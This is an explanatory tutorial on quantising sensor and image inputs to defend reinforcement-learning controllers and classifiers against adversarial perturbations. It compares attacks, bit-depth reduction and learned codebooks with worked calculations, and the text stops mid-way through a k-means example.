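# Quantising observations against adversarial perturbations: learned quantisation points and uniform bit-depth reduction

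## Perturbed observations, attackers and quantisers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model act badly. Quantising the input is a defence that takes relatively little computation. Before the model sees an input, a fixed rule replaces it with the nearest of a limited set of values. The aim is for the original and perturbed inputs to be replaced by the same value. Researchers first used this defence in image classification, where the input is a grid of pixel values, and later applied it to control, where the input is a list of sensor readings.

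### A robot with false readings

A common test case in control is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. According to the reference page, Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the robot's controller receives 17 numbers every 0.008 seconds: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities. It then outputs six torques, one per hinge. For each step it stays upright, the robot earns one point plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1000 steps but ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian.

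Suppose somebody alters those 17 numbers on their way to the controller, so that a knee angle of 0.30 arrives as 0.33. The knee has not moved, but the controller applies the torque that would suit a slightly different posture. In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how much such errors can lower a controller's score. Their undefended controller scored 6242 on average with true readings and 6067 with random errors of up to 0.05 per reading. Errors within the same limit, but chosen by the strongest attacker they tried, reduced the score to 1782.

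In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In all the work below, the policy is a neural network, and it often outputs a probability distribution over actions (a mean torque and a spread, for instance) instead of a single action. The return is the total reward of an episode. The Q function, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many training algorithms learn an estimate of Q alongside the policy, and an attacker can use that estimate.

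### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the situation its formal model. They start from the ordinary Markov decision process: the world is in a state s, the agent acts, and state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. To this they add an adversary ν, a function that turns the true state s into a false observation ν(s). The agent chooses its action from ν(s), while the world moves on from s. The false observation must lie in a permitted set B(s), which in their experiments is a box around the truth:

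B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The number ε is the perturbation budget. At ε = 0.05, the attacker may report a true reading of 0.30 as anything from 0.25 to 0.35, and may shift each of the other sixteen readings by up to the same amount, at every step. The scale of the readings matters when comparing budgets. Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised readings in the robot tasks, so their 0.05 is not 0.05 radians. For images, they scale pixels from 0 to 1, so ε = 1/255 is one level of brightness.

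"Robust reinforcement learning" also refers to a different problem, in which the physics changes (a leg becomes heavier, for example) but the agent always sees the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) cautions against confusing this problem with that of perturbed observations. Quantising observations has no obvious bearing on changes in the physics.

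In the formal model, once the policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem in which the robot's losses are the attacker's rewards, so an attacker can also learn by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues prove that the defender may have no policy that is best in every state under the worst attack. They also construct a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

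They prove that the loss in expected return is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest single reward, where γ is the discount on future rewards. At the common choice of γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no two expected returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. I would not read it as a numerical guarantee for a real robot, but it suggests defending a policy by making it respond to the false observation much as it would to the true one.

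### How an attacker finds a harmful perturbation

A 17-dimensional box is too large to search blindly, and an image has thousands of coordinates. But neural networks are differentiable, so an attacker who holds a copy of the network can compute how a small change in each input coordinate would alter the output. Projected gradient descent uses this repeatedly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

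xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇L) )

L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as a classifier's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives the direction of increase, and its sign keeps only "up" or "down" for each coordinate. The attacker moves every coordinate in that direction by the step size η, and the projection Π then moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. For example, if the true reading is 0.30, the budget is 0.05, the step is 0.02 and the gradient stays positive, the reading goes to 0.32, 0.34 and then 0.36, which the projection cuts to 0.35. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full length ε.

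Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjecture from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. This depends on the gradients being informative. A quantiser is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero and the search doesn't move, which is why testing a quantiser requires attacks adapted to it.

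### Five attacks on a controller

Control experiments use five attacks. Three run the same gradient search, usually for ten steps, but each with a different L. The table gives the return that Luu and colleagues measured for the undefended Walker2d controller under each attack at ε = 0.05.

| Attack | What the attacker looks for | What the attacker needs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6242 |
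| Random | nothing; draws a point from the box | nothing | 6067 |
| Action Diff | the largest change in the action | the policy | 3700 |
| Min Q | the action with the lowest Q | the policy and its Q function | 3524 |
| Robust Sarsa | the same, with a freshly learned Q | the policy and recorded episodes | 3854 |
| PA-AD | the worst course over a whole episode | the policy and many episodes of practice | 1782 |

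Random is a baseline for noise alone. Action Diff, introduced by Zhang and colleagues as the maximal action difference attack, searches for the false observation that shifts the policy's action distribution furthest. At the true observation, both the difference and its gradient are zero, so a plain gradient search that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the steps. The formula in Luu and colleagues' paper starts exactly at the true observation, but their code presumably displaces the start, since the attack clearly works in their results.

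A large change in the action is not always harmful. Min Q targets harm directly by minimising Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value, in the robot's true state s, of the action it takes on seeing ŝ. An earlier version computed the gradient as if the robot were in the false state, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. Min Q's weakness is that it relies on the Q function learned during training. That function may be poor, and some algorithms, such as the widely used PPO, never learn one.

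Robust Sarsa removes the dependence. The attacker learns a new Q function by observing the frozen policy, with an added penalty that keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, so that its gradient is a reliable guide. The attack then proceeds as in Min Q. Zhang and colleagues trained a Walker2d controller with PPO that would have looked robust if tested with Action Diff alone, which lowered its return only from 4619.5 to 4469.1, but Robust Sarsa lowered the return to 913.7.

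These attacks still choose each perturbation on its own. Min Q and Robust Sarsa account for later rewards through Q, but Q estimates those rewards as if the policy will see true readings from the next step on. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attackers myopic because they spoil only the present action, while an attacker that plans ahead might lead the agent over several steps into a low-reward state. The paper's attack, PA-AD, plans ahead using two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning on the negative of the victim's reward, decides which action to push the victim towards. An "actor", which requires no training, then searches the box for the false observation that brings the victim's action closest to that target. This division keeps the learning problem small, since the director chooses six torques in Walker2d instead of 17 false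 readings, and a move from a handful of options in a video game instead of a whole image.

Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director yields the strongest possible attacker, but a director trained for a limited time may fall short of that. In HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, a rival attacker that learns the perturbation directly did more damage than PA-AD (a return of −660 against −356). In the video game Pong, however, PA-AD took an agent from the best possible score, 21, to the worst, −21, with a budget of 0.0002. That budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so an attacker restricted to whole levels could not produce the perturbation.

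Luu and colleagues rank the five attacks in the order of the table, weakest first. This order seems generally right, but it doesn't always hold. Robust Sarsa did less damage than Min Q in Walker2d, though the results varied so much between runs that I wouldn't give the difference much weight. In Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, Action Diff did the most damage and PA-AD the least apart from Random. The sensible figure to quote for a defence is its worst result over all the attacks.

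### Where quantisers stand among the defences

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, changes the model. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, an inner search finds the perturbation with the highest loss for each training example, and training then adjusts the network to lower that loss. This worked well for their image classifiers, but it can fail badly when applied naively to control. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO controller during half of its training steps, it never learned to walk, and its return with true readings was −11. They instead added a smoothness penalty to training, which penalises the policy for changing its action anywhere within the box. One Walker2d controller trained this way kept a clean return of 4486.6, and its worst return under their attacks was 2076.1, compared with 913.7 without the penalty. Sun and colleagues later reduced the return of a controller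 of this type to 1042 using the PA-AD attack.

Denoisers instead try to reconstruct the true observation from the perturbed one and pass the result to an unchanged policy. But a denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through it. Luu and colleagues tested one on Ant, a four-legged robot. The average return over true observations and the five attacks was 3059.5 when the attackers ignored the denoiser and 2182.3 when they took it into account. With no defence, it was 2136.8.

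A quantiser also works on the input, but it coarsens the observation rather than reconstructing it, so some real detail is lost along with the perturbation. The training algorithm can stay the same, although in the control work the agent usually trains on quantised observations from the start and so learns to act on coarse input.

### Quantiser, codebook, cell

A quantiser replaces each input with the nearest member of a fixed finite set. For example, if the set is {0, 0.2, 0.5}, an input of 0.31 becomes 0.2.

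The codebook is that set, and each member is a quantisation point. K is the number of points, here K = 3.

A cell is the region of inputs that all go to the same point. The cell of 0.2 runs from 0.1 to 0.35, halfway to the neighbouring point on each side, so 0.28 and 0.31 both become 0.2.

The quantisation points may be evenly spaced (bit-depth reduction) or learned from data. A learned codebook may cover one coordinate at a time, as in Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, or consist of complete observation vectors, as in the study by Luu, Kang and colleagues. The two kinds can give different outputs. For example, the whole-vector codebook {(0, 0), (1, 1)} maps the observation (0.9, 0.4) to (1, 1), the nearer vector, while rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1 gives (1, 0).

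A quantiser is a step function whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps, so gradients do not pass through it. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimate, which computes the output with the quantiser in place but treats the quantiser as the identity function when computing gradients. For example, if the quantiser maps 0.31 to 0.2 and the loss has slope 4 at 0.2, the estimated slope at 0.31 is 4, although the true slope is 0. People use this estimate to train models, and attackers can use it too.

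### What the attacker knows

Every attack in the table except Random requires the policy network. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the model but not the quantiser. Luu, Kang and colleagues simulate this by computing the perturbation as if there were no quantiser, then quantising the perturbed observation at test time. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows both and searches for observations that do harm after quantising. The two cases are the same when there is no quantiser or other transformation of the input, and Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues call their attacks white-box in that older sense.

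## When quantising removes a perturbation and when it enlarges it

If the controller first rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1, the true knee angle of 0.30 and the perturbed reading of 0.33 both become 0.3, so the perturbation disappears. If the true angle is 0.34 instead, the same error of 0.03 produces a reading of 0.37. Rounding then turns the true angle into 0.3 and the perturbed reading into 0.4, which enlarges the error from 0.03 to 0.1.

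Whether a quantiser removes or enlarges an error depends on how close the true reading is to the edge of its cell. Judging a quantiser therefore requires knowing how many readings lie near an edge and how far the output jumps when a reading crosses it. Calculations below without a cited source are original.

### One coordinate

If an input is more than ε from both edges of its cell, no permitted perturbation can move it out of the cell, so the quantiser outputs the same point as it would for the true value. If the input is less than ε from an edge, a perturbation can move it across, and the output then changes by the whole gap between two quantisation points, however small the perturbation. For example, with quantisation points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the edges lie at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. A reading of 0.249 becomes 0.2, but a perturbation of 0.002 takes it to 0.251, which becomes 0.3, so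 the output moves fifty times as far as the input.

The unaffected share is the proportion of inputs that the attacker cannot push out of their cells. In bit-depth reduction with bin width w, each cell has a vulnerable strip of width ε at either end. If the data are evenly spread, the unaffected share of one coordinate is therefore

1 − 2ε/w

as long as ε is less than w/2, and zero beyond that. With w = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it is 80%.

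An observation survives intact only if every one of its coordinates does. If the coordinates are independent, the share for d coordinates is (1 − 2ε/w) raised to the power d, which shrinks quickly:

| Coordinates | ε = 0.001, w = 0.1 | ε = 0.01, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% |
| 4 (Inverted Pendulum) | 92% | 41% |
| 17 (Walker2d) | 71% | 2% |
| 111 (Ant) | 11% | about 2 in 100 billion |
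| 3072 (a 32 × 32 colour image) | practically none | practically none |

The joints of a walking robot move together, so its readings are not independent and the true shares will differ somewhat. The criterion is also strict, since an observation with one altered reading out of 17 may do little harm. But with more than a handful of sensors, bit-depth reduction is very unlikely to restore the whole input exactly unless the budget is tiny compared with the bin width.

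In their study of whole-vector codebooks, Luu and colleagues also tested bit-depth reduction on five simulated robots, tuning the bin width w for each. The perturbation budget ε was at least half the bin width in every case. The ratio 2ε/w was 1 in Walker2d and Hopper, 5 in Reacher, 6 in Ant and 12 in Inverted Pendulum. No reading can lie further than w/2 from a bin edge, so at a ratio of 1 or more every reading is within ε of an edge, however the data are distributed. An attacker who takes account of the quantiser can therefore move practically every reading to a different level.

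If an attacker ignores the quantisation, some of the perturbations will have no effect. In Walker2d, with w = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, if the readings are evenly spread, raising every reading by 0.05 moves about half of them to the next level and leaves the rest at the same level.

Stored images are a special case because their pixels already sit on whole brightness levels, in the middle of the cells that 8-bit rounding creates. Rounding therefore erases any change smaller than half a level. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) measured how this affects an attack that must produce a valid 8-bit image. The attack fooled a classifier on every photograph tested, however it handled rounding. With 100 gradient steps and a single rounding at the end, the perturbation's average Euclidean size was 1.43. Rounding after every step, so that later steps could compensate, reduced it to 0.32, and adjusting the length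 of each step in anticipation of the rounding reduced it to 0.28.

When used as a defence, bit-depth reduction uses much coarser levels than the image format. Clean pixel values can therefore lie anywhere in a bin, including right beside an edge, so an attacker no longer has to change a value by half a bin to move it into the next one.

### Whole observation vectors

A whole-vector codebook sets cell boundaries for all coordinates jointly, not for each coordinate separately. The boundary between two points c₁ and cⱼ is the set of inputs equally far from both, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. The tolerance radius of an input x is the largest budget at which the attacker cannot push x out of its cell.

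Let x lie in the cell of c₁, and let δ be the perturbation. The perturbed input stays nearer to c₁ than to cⱼ as long as

‖x + δ − c₁‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − cⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Multiplying out the squares and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

2 δ · (cⱼ − c₁) ≤ ‖x − cⱼ‖² − ‖x − c₁‖²

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the perturbation. The attacker makes the left-hand side as large as possible by moving every coordinate the full ε towards cⱼ, which gives 2ε‖cⱼ − c₁‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Solving for ε, and taking the point cⱼ that is easiest to reach, gives the tolerance radius:

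r(x) = min over j ≠ 1 of (‖x − cⱼ‖² − ‖x − c₁‖²) / (2 ‖cⱼ − c₁‖₁)

For example, let the codebook be c₁ = (0, 0) and c₂ = (1, 1), and let x = (0.2, 0.1). The squared distances from x are 0.05 to c₁ and 1.45 to c₂, and the absolute coordinate differences between c₁ and c₂ add up to 2. The radius is therefore (1.45 − 0.05) / (2 × 2) = 0.35. As a check, adding 0.35 to both coordinates gives (0.55, 0.45), which is equally far from c₁ and c₂. A slightly larger perturbation has a length of about 0.49 but moves the output from c₁ to c₂, a distance of 1.41.

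The formula comes from work on classifiers that label each input by its nearest stored example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) finds the smallest harmful perturbation by computing the distance from the input to each cell with a different label. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the distance to the boundary between two stored points under several measures of perturbation size, including the largest change to any coordinate, the measure used for ε here.

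For a classifier, this distance may understate the true radius, because crossing into the cell of another example with the same label does not change the prediction. Every crossing changes a quantiser's output, so the minimum over all other points is the exact radius. Computing it takes one comparison per quantisation point, so a tester can calculate the radius for every recorded observation and count how many radii exceed the perturbation budget.

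Voráček and Hein also show that the radius never shrinks, and may grow, if inputs must stay in a fixed range, as pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose c₁ = (0.2, 0.6), c₂ = (0.8, 1.0) and x = (0.2, 0.9). The formula gives a radius of 0.14, but an attack of that size would have to raise the second coordinate to 1.04. Since the second coordinate has to stop at 1, the first must move further, and the radius rises to about 0.167.

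Whole-vector cells can be much harder to leave than the cells of coordinate-by-coordinate rounding. Suppose there are 17 coordinates, each spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If a quantiser rounds each coordinate to 0 or 1, the attacker only needs to move the coordinate nearest to 0.5 across that edge, an average distance of 0.5/18, or about 0.03. With a whole-vector codebook of just two points, all zeros and all ones, the radius is 0.5 minus the average of the coordinates, or about 0.25. The radius is larger because the choice between the two points depends on the sum of all the coordinates, so having one coordinate near 0.5 is not enough for a small perturbation to change the output.

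The codebook's drawback is lower resolution. Rounding 17 readings to 0 or 1 can produce 2¹⁷ = 131,072 different outputs, whereas the two-point codebook can produce only two. The codebook that Luu and colleagues used in Walker2d had 100,000 points, which is fewer than the number of outputs from rounding to 0 or 1 and far fewer than the number from rounding to the nearest 0.1. I would therefore attribute much of the difference between the two methods to cell size, and only part of it to learning.

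### The average displacement

The unaffected share and the tolerance radius show which inputs are safe, but not how much the perturbation harms the rest. To a first approximation, a small perturbation changes a network's output by the sum, over all coordinates, of each coordinate's displacement times the network's slope in that coordinate. If the slopes are similar, shifting ten coordinates by 0.01 each has about the same effect as shifting one by 0.1 and leaving the other nine unchanged. With many coordinates, the harm therefore depends on the displacement in the attacker's chosen direction, averaged over inputs.

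Suppose the attacker wants one coordinate to go up. Rounding never reverses the order of two inputs, so pushing by the full ε is the best choice. Only inputs less than ε below a boundary will cross it. For small ε, their share of the data is about ε times the density of the data at the boundary, and each of them moves by the gap between the two neighbouring quantisation points. Adding up the boundaries gives

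average displacement ≈ ε × Σ (gap at the boundary × density at the boundary)

Without a quantiser, the displacement is ε. The sum is therefore the factor by which quantising multiplies the attacker's average push.

For evenly spread data, the factor is 1 away from the ends of the range. For example, at w = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a tenth of the inputs jump by 0.1 and the rest don't move, so the average change is 0.01. Inputs at the top of the range have no higher level to jump to, which lowers the factor over the whole range to 1 − 1/K for K equal cells. This is a reduction of 25% at K = 4 but only about 6% at K = 16. Learning where to place the boundaries doesn't help either, because the density is the same everywhere and only the total of the gaps between levels matters.

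For data from a standard normal distribution with K = 4, the learned points that minimise the mean squared error are about ±0.453 and ±1.510, with boundaries at 0 and ±0.982. The gap between points is 0.906 at the central boundary, where the density is 0.399, and 1.058 at each outer boundary, where the density is 0.246. The factor is 0.906 × 0.399 + 2 × 1.058 × 0.246, or about 0.88. The best evenly spaced levels are 0.996 apart and also give 0.88, so learning the points makes practically no difference by this measure for a bell-shaped distribution.

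For normal data, the defender gives up 12% of the variance in the reading to take 12% off the attacker's average push. By Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions, the factor for either of these codebooks is exactly 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared quantising error to the data's variance. With the best two points, the factor falls to 0.64 and the lost variance rises to 36%; with eight points, the factor is 0.97 and the loss is 3%.

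The defender gets a better trade-off when the data are clustered. Suppose half the readings are normally distributed around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the factor for four codebooks, again for perturbations much smaller than the width of a cluster.

| Codebook | Boundaries | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Two learned points: ±1 | 0 | practically 0 |
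| Three evenly spaced levels: −1, 0, 1 | ±0.5 | about 0.00001ε |
| Four learned points: ±0.92, ±1.08 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.64ε |
| Four evenly spaced levels: ±0.5, ±1.5 | −1, 0, 1 | 4.0ε |

With learned points at ±1, the only boundary lies ten standard deviations from either cluster, so almost no input is close enough for a perturbation to push it across. Levels at ±0.5 and ±1.5 are the worst choice, because two of their boundaries each pass through the middle of a cluster. The density at each of these boundaries is about 2 and the gap between levels is 1, so together the two boundaries enlarge a small perturbation by a factor of about 4 on average. At ε = 0.05, the average displacement is 0.19.

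Evenly spaced levels can still work well. Levels at −1, 0 and 1 are as far apart as levels at ±0.5 and ±1.5, but they work almost perfectly because their boundaries happen to fall in empty regions. Learning the points does not guarantee a good result. With four points for two clusters, the learning procedure puts two points in each cluster, and the boundary between those two points falls at the peak of the density. The gaps between the points are small there, so the factor is still below 1, but most of the advantage is lost.

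Learned quantisation points help when the boundaries between them fall where data are scarce. Training with squared error encourages this only indirectly, because the loss measures the distance from each input to its quantisation point and has no term for where the boundaries fall. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) bases its theory of image defences on the same condition, that pixel values form well-separated clusters.

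Robot readings probably fall somewhere between these cases. A joint that swings back and forth spends more time near the ends of its swing than near the middle. If the swing were a perfect sine wave, the boundary between two learned points would fall in the middle, where the density is lowest, and the factor would be 0.41. With evenly spread data and two points the factor is 0.5, so the gain from this sort of unevenness is modest.

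### Equal averages can hide larger distances

Quantising evenly spread data leaves the average displacement unchanged but can increase the Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance squares each displacement before adding, so one large jump counts for more than many small shifts with the same total. For a push of ε smaller than w, a share ε/w of the coordinates jumps by w, so the mean squared displacement is εw, compared with ε² without quantising. With w = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the root mean square displacement rises from 0.01 to about 0.032. For pushes larger than w, the excess remains but becomes proportionally smaller. Quantising evenly spread data therefore never reduces the root mean square displacement between clean and perturbed inputs.

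Other distributions can behave differently, as an experiment on an image classifier shows. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) perturbed 128 small photographs with budgets of 1 to 8 brightness levels out of 255. They measured the Euclidean distance between the network's first-layer outputs for the clean and perturbed versions, relative to the size of the clean output, before and after rounding the outputs to eight evenly spaced levels. Rounding reduced the distance at small budgets and enlarged it at budgets above 3.

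The reduction may occur because the last step of that layer replaces every negative value with zero, which puts many outputs on the lowest quantisation level, some way from the nearest boundary. A small perturbation leaves them in their cell, while a larger one moves more of them across the boundary. Lin and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the rule about boundaries and density.

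They attribute the harm at larger budgets to amplification inside the network. A small perturbation in the image grows from layer to layer until it pushes values into other cells, and rounding then enlarges the difference further. A network that rounded every layer's outputs to 5 bits (32 levels) had 94.7% accuracy on clean images, against 94.8% without rounding. Under a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels, its accuracy was 30.2%, against 39.3% without rounding.

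Lin and colleagues then added a training penalty that discourages each layer from enlarging differences between its inputs. With the strongest penalty they report, the 5-bit network scored 51.8% under attack and its unrounded counterpart 49.1%. Rounding therefore raised the score by nearly three points, whereas without the penalty it had lowered it by nine. The experiment rounded values inside the network rather than its input, and it used a one-step attack, which is a weak test. Still, it shows that the same quantiser can help or harm depending on the size of the perturbation that reaches it.

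### What the bound on lost return can and cannot explain

Both studies of learned codebooks in control offer a theoretical reason why transforming observations should protect an agent. Write q for the quantiser, V(s) for the expected discounted return from state s without an attacker, and V*(s) for the same return under the strongest attacker, with the quantiser in place in both cases. The bound is

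max over s of [V(s) − V*(s)] ≤ ζ × max over s and ŝ of ‖q(s) − q(ŝ)‖

where ŝ is any observation that the attacker may report in state s, and ζ is a constant. In words, the attacker can cost the agent no more than a constant times the largest distance between a clean and a perturbed observation after quantising. The derivation has four steps.

1. The quantiser and the policy network together form a policy, so the bound of Zhang and colleagues applies to them. It limits the loss to a constant, here called α, times the largest total variation distance.
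2. Total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two probability distributions differ. This is Pinsker's inequality.
3. Assume that the policy draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the observation and whose standard deviation σ does not. If the two means are μ and μ̂, then KL = ‖μ − μ̂‖² / 2σ².
4. Assume that the network is L-Lipschitz, which means that its output moves at most L times as far as its input. Then ‖μ − μ̂‖ ≤ L‖q(s) − q(ŝ)‖.

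Combining these gives ζ = αL/2σ. In the last step of the proofs in both papers, Luu and colleagues square the rest of the inequality but not L, so their constant contains √L where it should contain L. This makes the constant too small whenever L is above 1, but doesn't change the form of the bound.

ζ depends on the policy through L and σ, although both papers describe it as independent of the policy. An agent trained on coarsely quantised observations may well have a different L from one trained on exact observations, so the distance alone doesn't show which has the better guarantee. The proof also requires a fixed σ, but the controllers in the experiments with whole-vector codebooks use an algorithm whose standard deviation changes with the observation, which would add terms to the KL divergence.

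A larger problem appears when one calculates the distance on the right-hand side. In bit-depth reduction, the worst case for one coordinate is a reading just below a boundary. A push of ε then carries it across as many boundaries as fit, and its output moves by

w × ⌈ε/w⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. This is never less than ε as long as the levels cover the range of the readings, and without a quantiser the worst case is exactly ε. The table applies the formula to the budgets and bin widths of Luu and colleagues.

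| Task | Budget ε | Bin width w | Worst displacement of one reading | Compared with no quantiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | the same |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2 times |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 times |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | the same |
| Reacher | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 times |

If L and σ are the same with and without the quantiser, quantising leaves the bound unchanged in two of the tasks and loosens it in the other three. The bound alone therefore cannot explain why bit-depth reduction would protect an agent.

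Learned codebooks have much the same problem. Any quantiser with at least two points has a boundary, and the maximum covers all states, including those at the boundary. As ε approaches zero, the bound for an unquantised policy shrinks too, but the bound for a quantised policy stays at the size of a gap. The quantised bound is also far too weak in absolute terms. At γ = 0.99, it is informative only if the total variation distance is below about 0.01. If a single reading jumps by 0.1, this requires L to be less than about a fifth of σ, which means the controller hardly responds to its sensors.

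The argument is stronger when restricted to the states an agent visits, whereas Zhang and colleagues take the maximum over every state in the model. If no visited state lies within ε of a boundary, the quantiser outputs the same observations with and without an attacker, so the agent follows the same course and loses nothing. This happens in the two-cluster example, and Luu and colleagues probably have it in mind when they argue that a small codebook reduces the set of points to which an attacker can push an observation. For bit-depth reduction at the budgets in the table, no state is that far from a boundary, because 2ε is at least w in every task. Whether a whole-vector codebook meets the condition depends on the tolerance radii of the observations the agent encounters.

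In their study of per-coordinate codebooks, Luu and colleagues measured the distance between clean and perturbed inputs after quantising and compared it with the relative loss of performance under attack. They report a high Spearman correlation, so the two quantities rise and fall in nearly the same order. This correlation is good evidence that the distance after quantising tracks harm, at least for the agents they trained.

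The correlation between distance and loss is weaker evidence for the quantiser. A larger budget increases both, so if the comparison includes several budgets, I would expect a high correlation even without a quantiser. For the defence to work, quantising must reduce the distance at a given budget, and the calculations above suggest that this depends on where the boundaries fall in the data. Measuring the distance before and after quantising, on the same recorded observations and at the same budget, would test this directly.

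## Building the quantiser: evenly spaced levels or learned points

A quantiser's design determines where its cells end, and therefore which inputs a perturbation can push into a different cell. Evenly spaced levels need only one setting, either the number of levels or the distance between them. Learned points need data and a fitting procedure, and the objective the procedure minimises matters as much as the data.

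### Evenly spaced levels

For pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues write the rounding rule for K levels as

q(x) = ⌊(K − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (K − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With K = 8, a pixel of 0.30 gives 7 × 0.30 + 0.5 = 2.6, which rounds down to 2, so the output is 2/7, or about 0.286. The formula has K − 1 in it because the levels include both 0 and 1. The bin width is therefore 1/(K − 1), and the cells at the two ends are half as wide as the others.

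Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, use the same rule but count in bits. For i bits, they multiply the pixel by 2ⁱ − 1, round to a whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1, which gives K = 2ⁱ levels. In a colour image, they round the red, green and blue channels separately. Four bits leave 16 levels per channel, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and they found the result hard to tell from the original by eye. Fewer than four bits visibly degrade a colour photograph. One bit is enough for MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits, because nearly every pixel is close to black or white.

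Xu and colleagues advise against relying on a single rounding step. If the quantiser rounds to one bit, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a plain grey square, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. Changing a black pixel to 0.49 shifts it by about half the brightness range, so the perturbation is large, but the example shows how much control an attacker has over pixels near a rounding threshold. Xu and colleagues instead propose running the model on both the original and the rounded image, and rejecting the input if the two predictions differ too much.

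Sensor readings have no common range, so a fixed number of levels between 0 and 1 makes little sense for them. In their study of whole-vector codebooks, Luu and colleagues therefore set the bin width w and let the number of levels follow. With a level at zero, the rule is

q(x) = w × round(x / w)

With a bin width w of 0.1, a joint angle between −1 and 1 has 21 possible outputs, while a velocity between −10 and 10 has 201. The same bin width can be coarse for one sensor and fine for another. Luu and colleagues still used a single w for each robot, trying 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 in four tasks and wider bins, up to 0.5, in Reacher. A builder could instead divide every coordinate by its standard deviation before rounding, so that w is the same fraction of each sensor's usual spread. The perturbation budget ε must then be divided by the same standard deviations to be compared correctly with w.

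### When an even grid merges two classes

Chen and colleagues use single-pixel images to show what can go wrong when the levels are chosen without regard to the data. The pixel value is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to the two levels 0 and 1 turns both into 1, so no classifier can tell them apart.

If the two points are 0.6 and 1 instead, the edge lies at 0.8, and an attacker has to move a typical pixel by 0.2 to change the output. Evenly spaced levels can also separate these classes, but they need a third level. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.5 and a pixel of 1 stays at 1. The edge is then at 0.75, so an attacker has to move a pixel of 0.6 by only 0.15, and the level at 0 goes unused. Learning the points saves a level here and centres the edge between the classes.

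For some data, no codebook gives both accuracy and robustness. Chen and colleagues imagine dividing the range from 0 to 1 into m narrow stripes that belong alternately to two classes. If there are far fewer points than stripes, each cell covers stripes of both classes and accuracy collapses. Placing one point in the middle of each stripe gives perfect accuracy, but the cells are then only 1/m wide. For m = 100, a perturbation larger than 0.005, little more than one brightness level, can push any pixel into a neighbouring cell. No other defence could do better in this example, because the true class changes over the same distance. For real images, Chen and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier's decisions may be about as fragmented as the stripes, even though the true classes are not.

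### A k-means run by hand

The standard way to learn quantisation points is k-means, which repeats two steps:

1. Assign each data value to its nearest point.
2. Move each point to the mean of the values assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the total squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances between the values and their assigned points. The procedure stops when the assignments no longer change. The final points depend on the initial ones.

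For example, a sensor might give the ten readings 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.28, 0.32, 0.36, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.96. Eight of them lie in the lower part of the range. With K = 3, we start from the evenly spaced levels 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Round | Points | Edges | Groups | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
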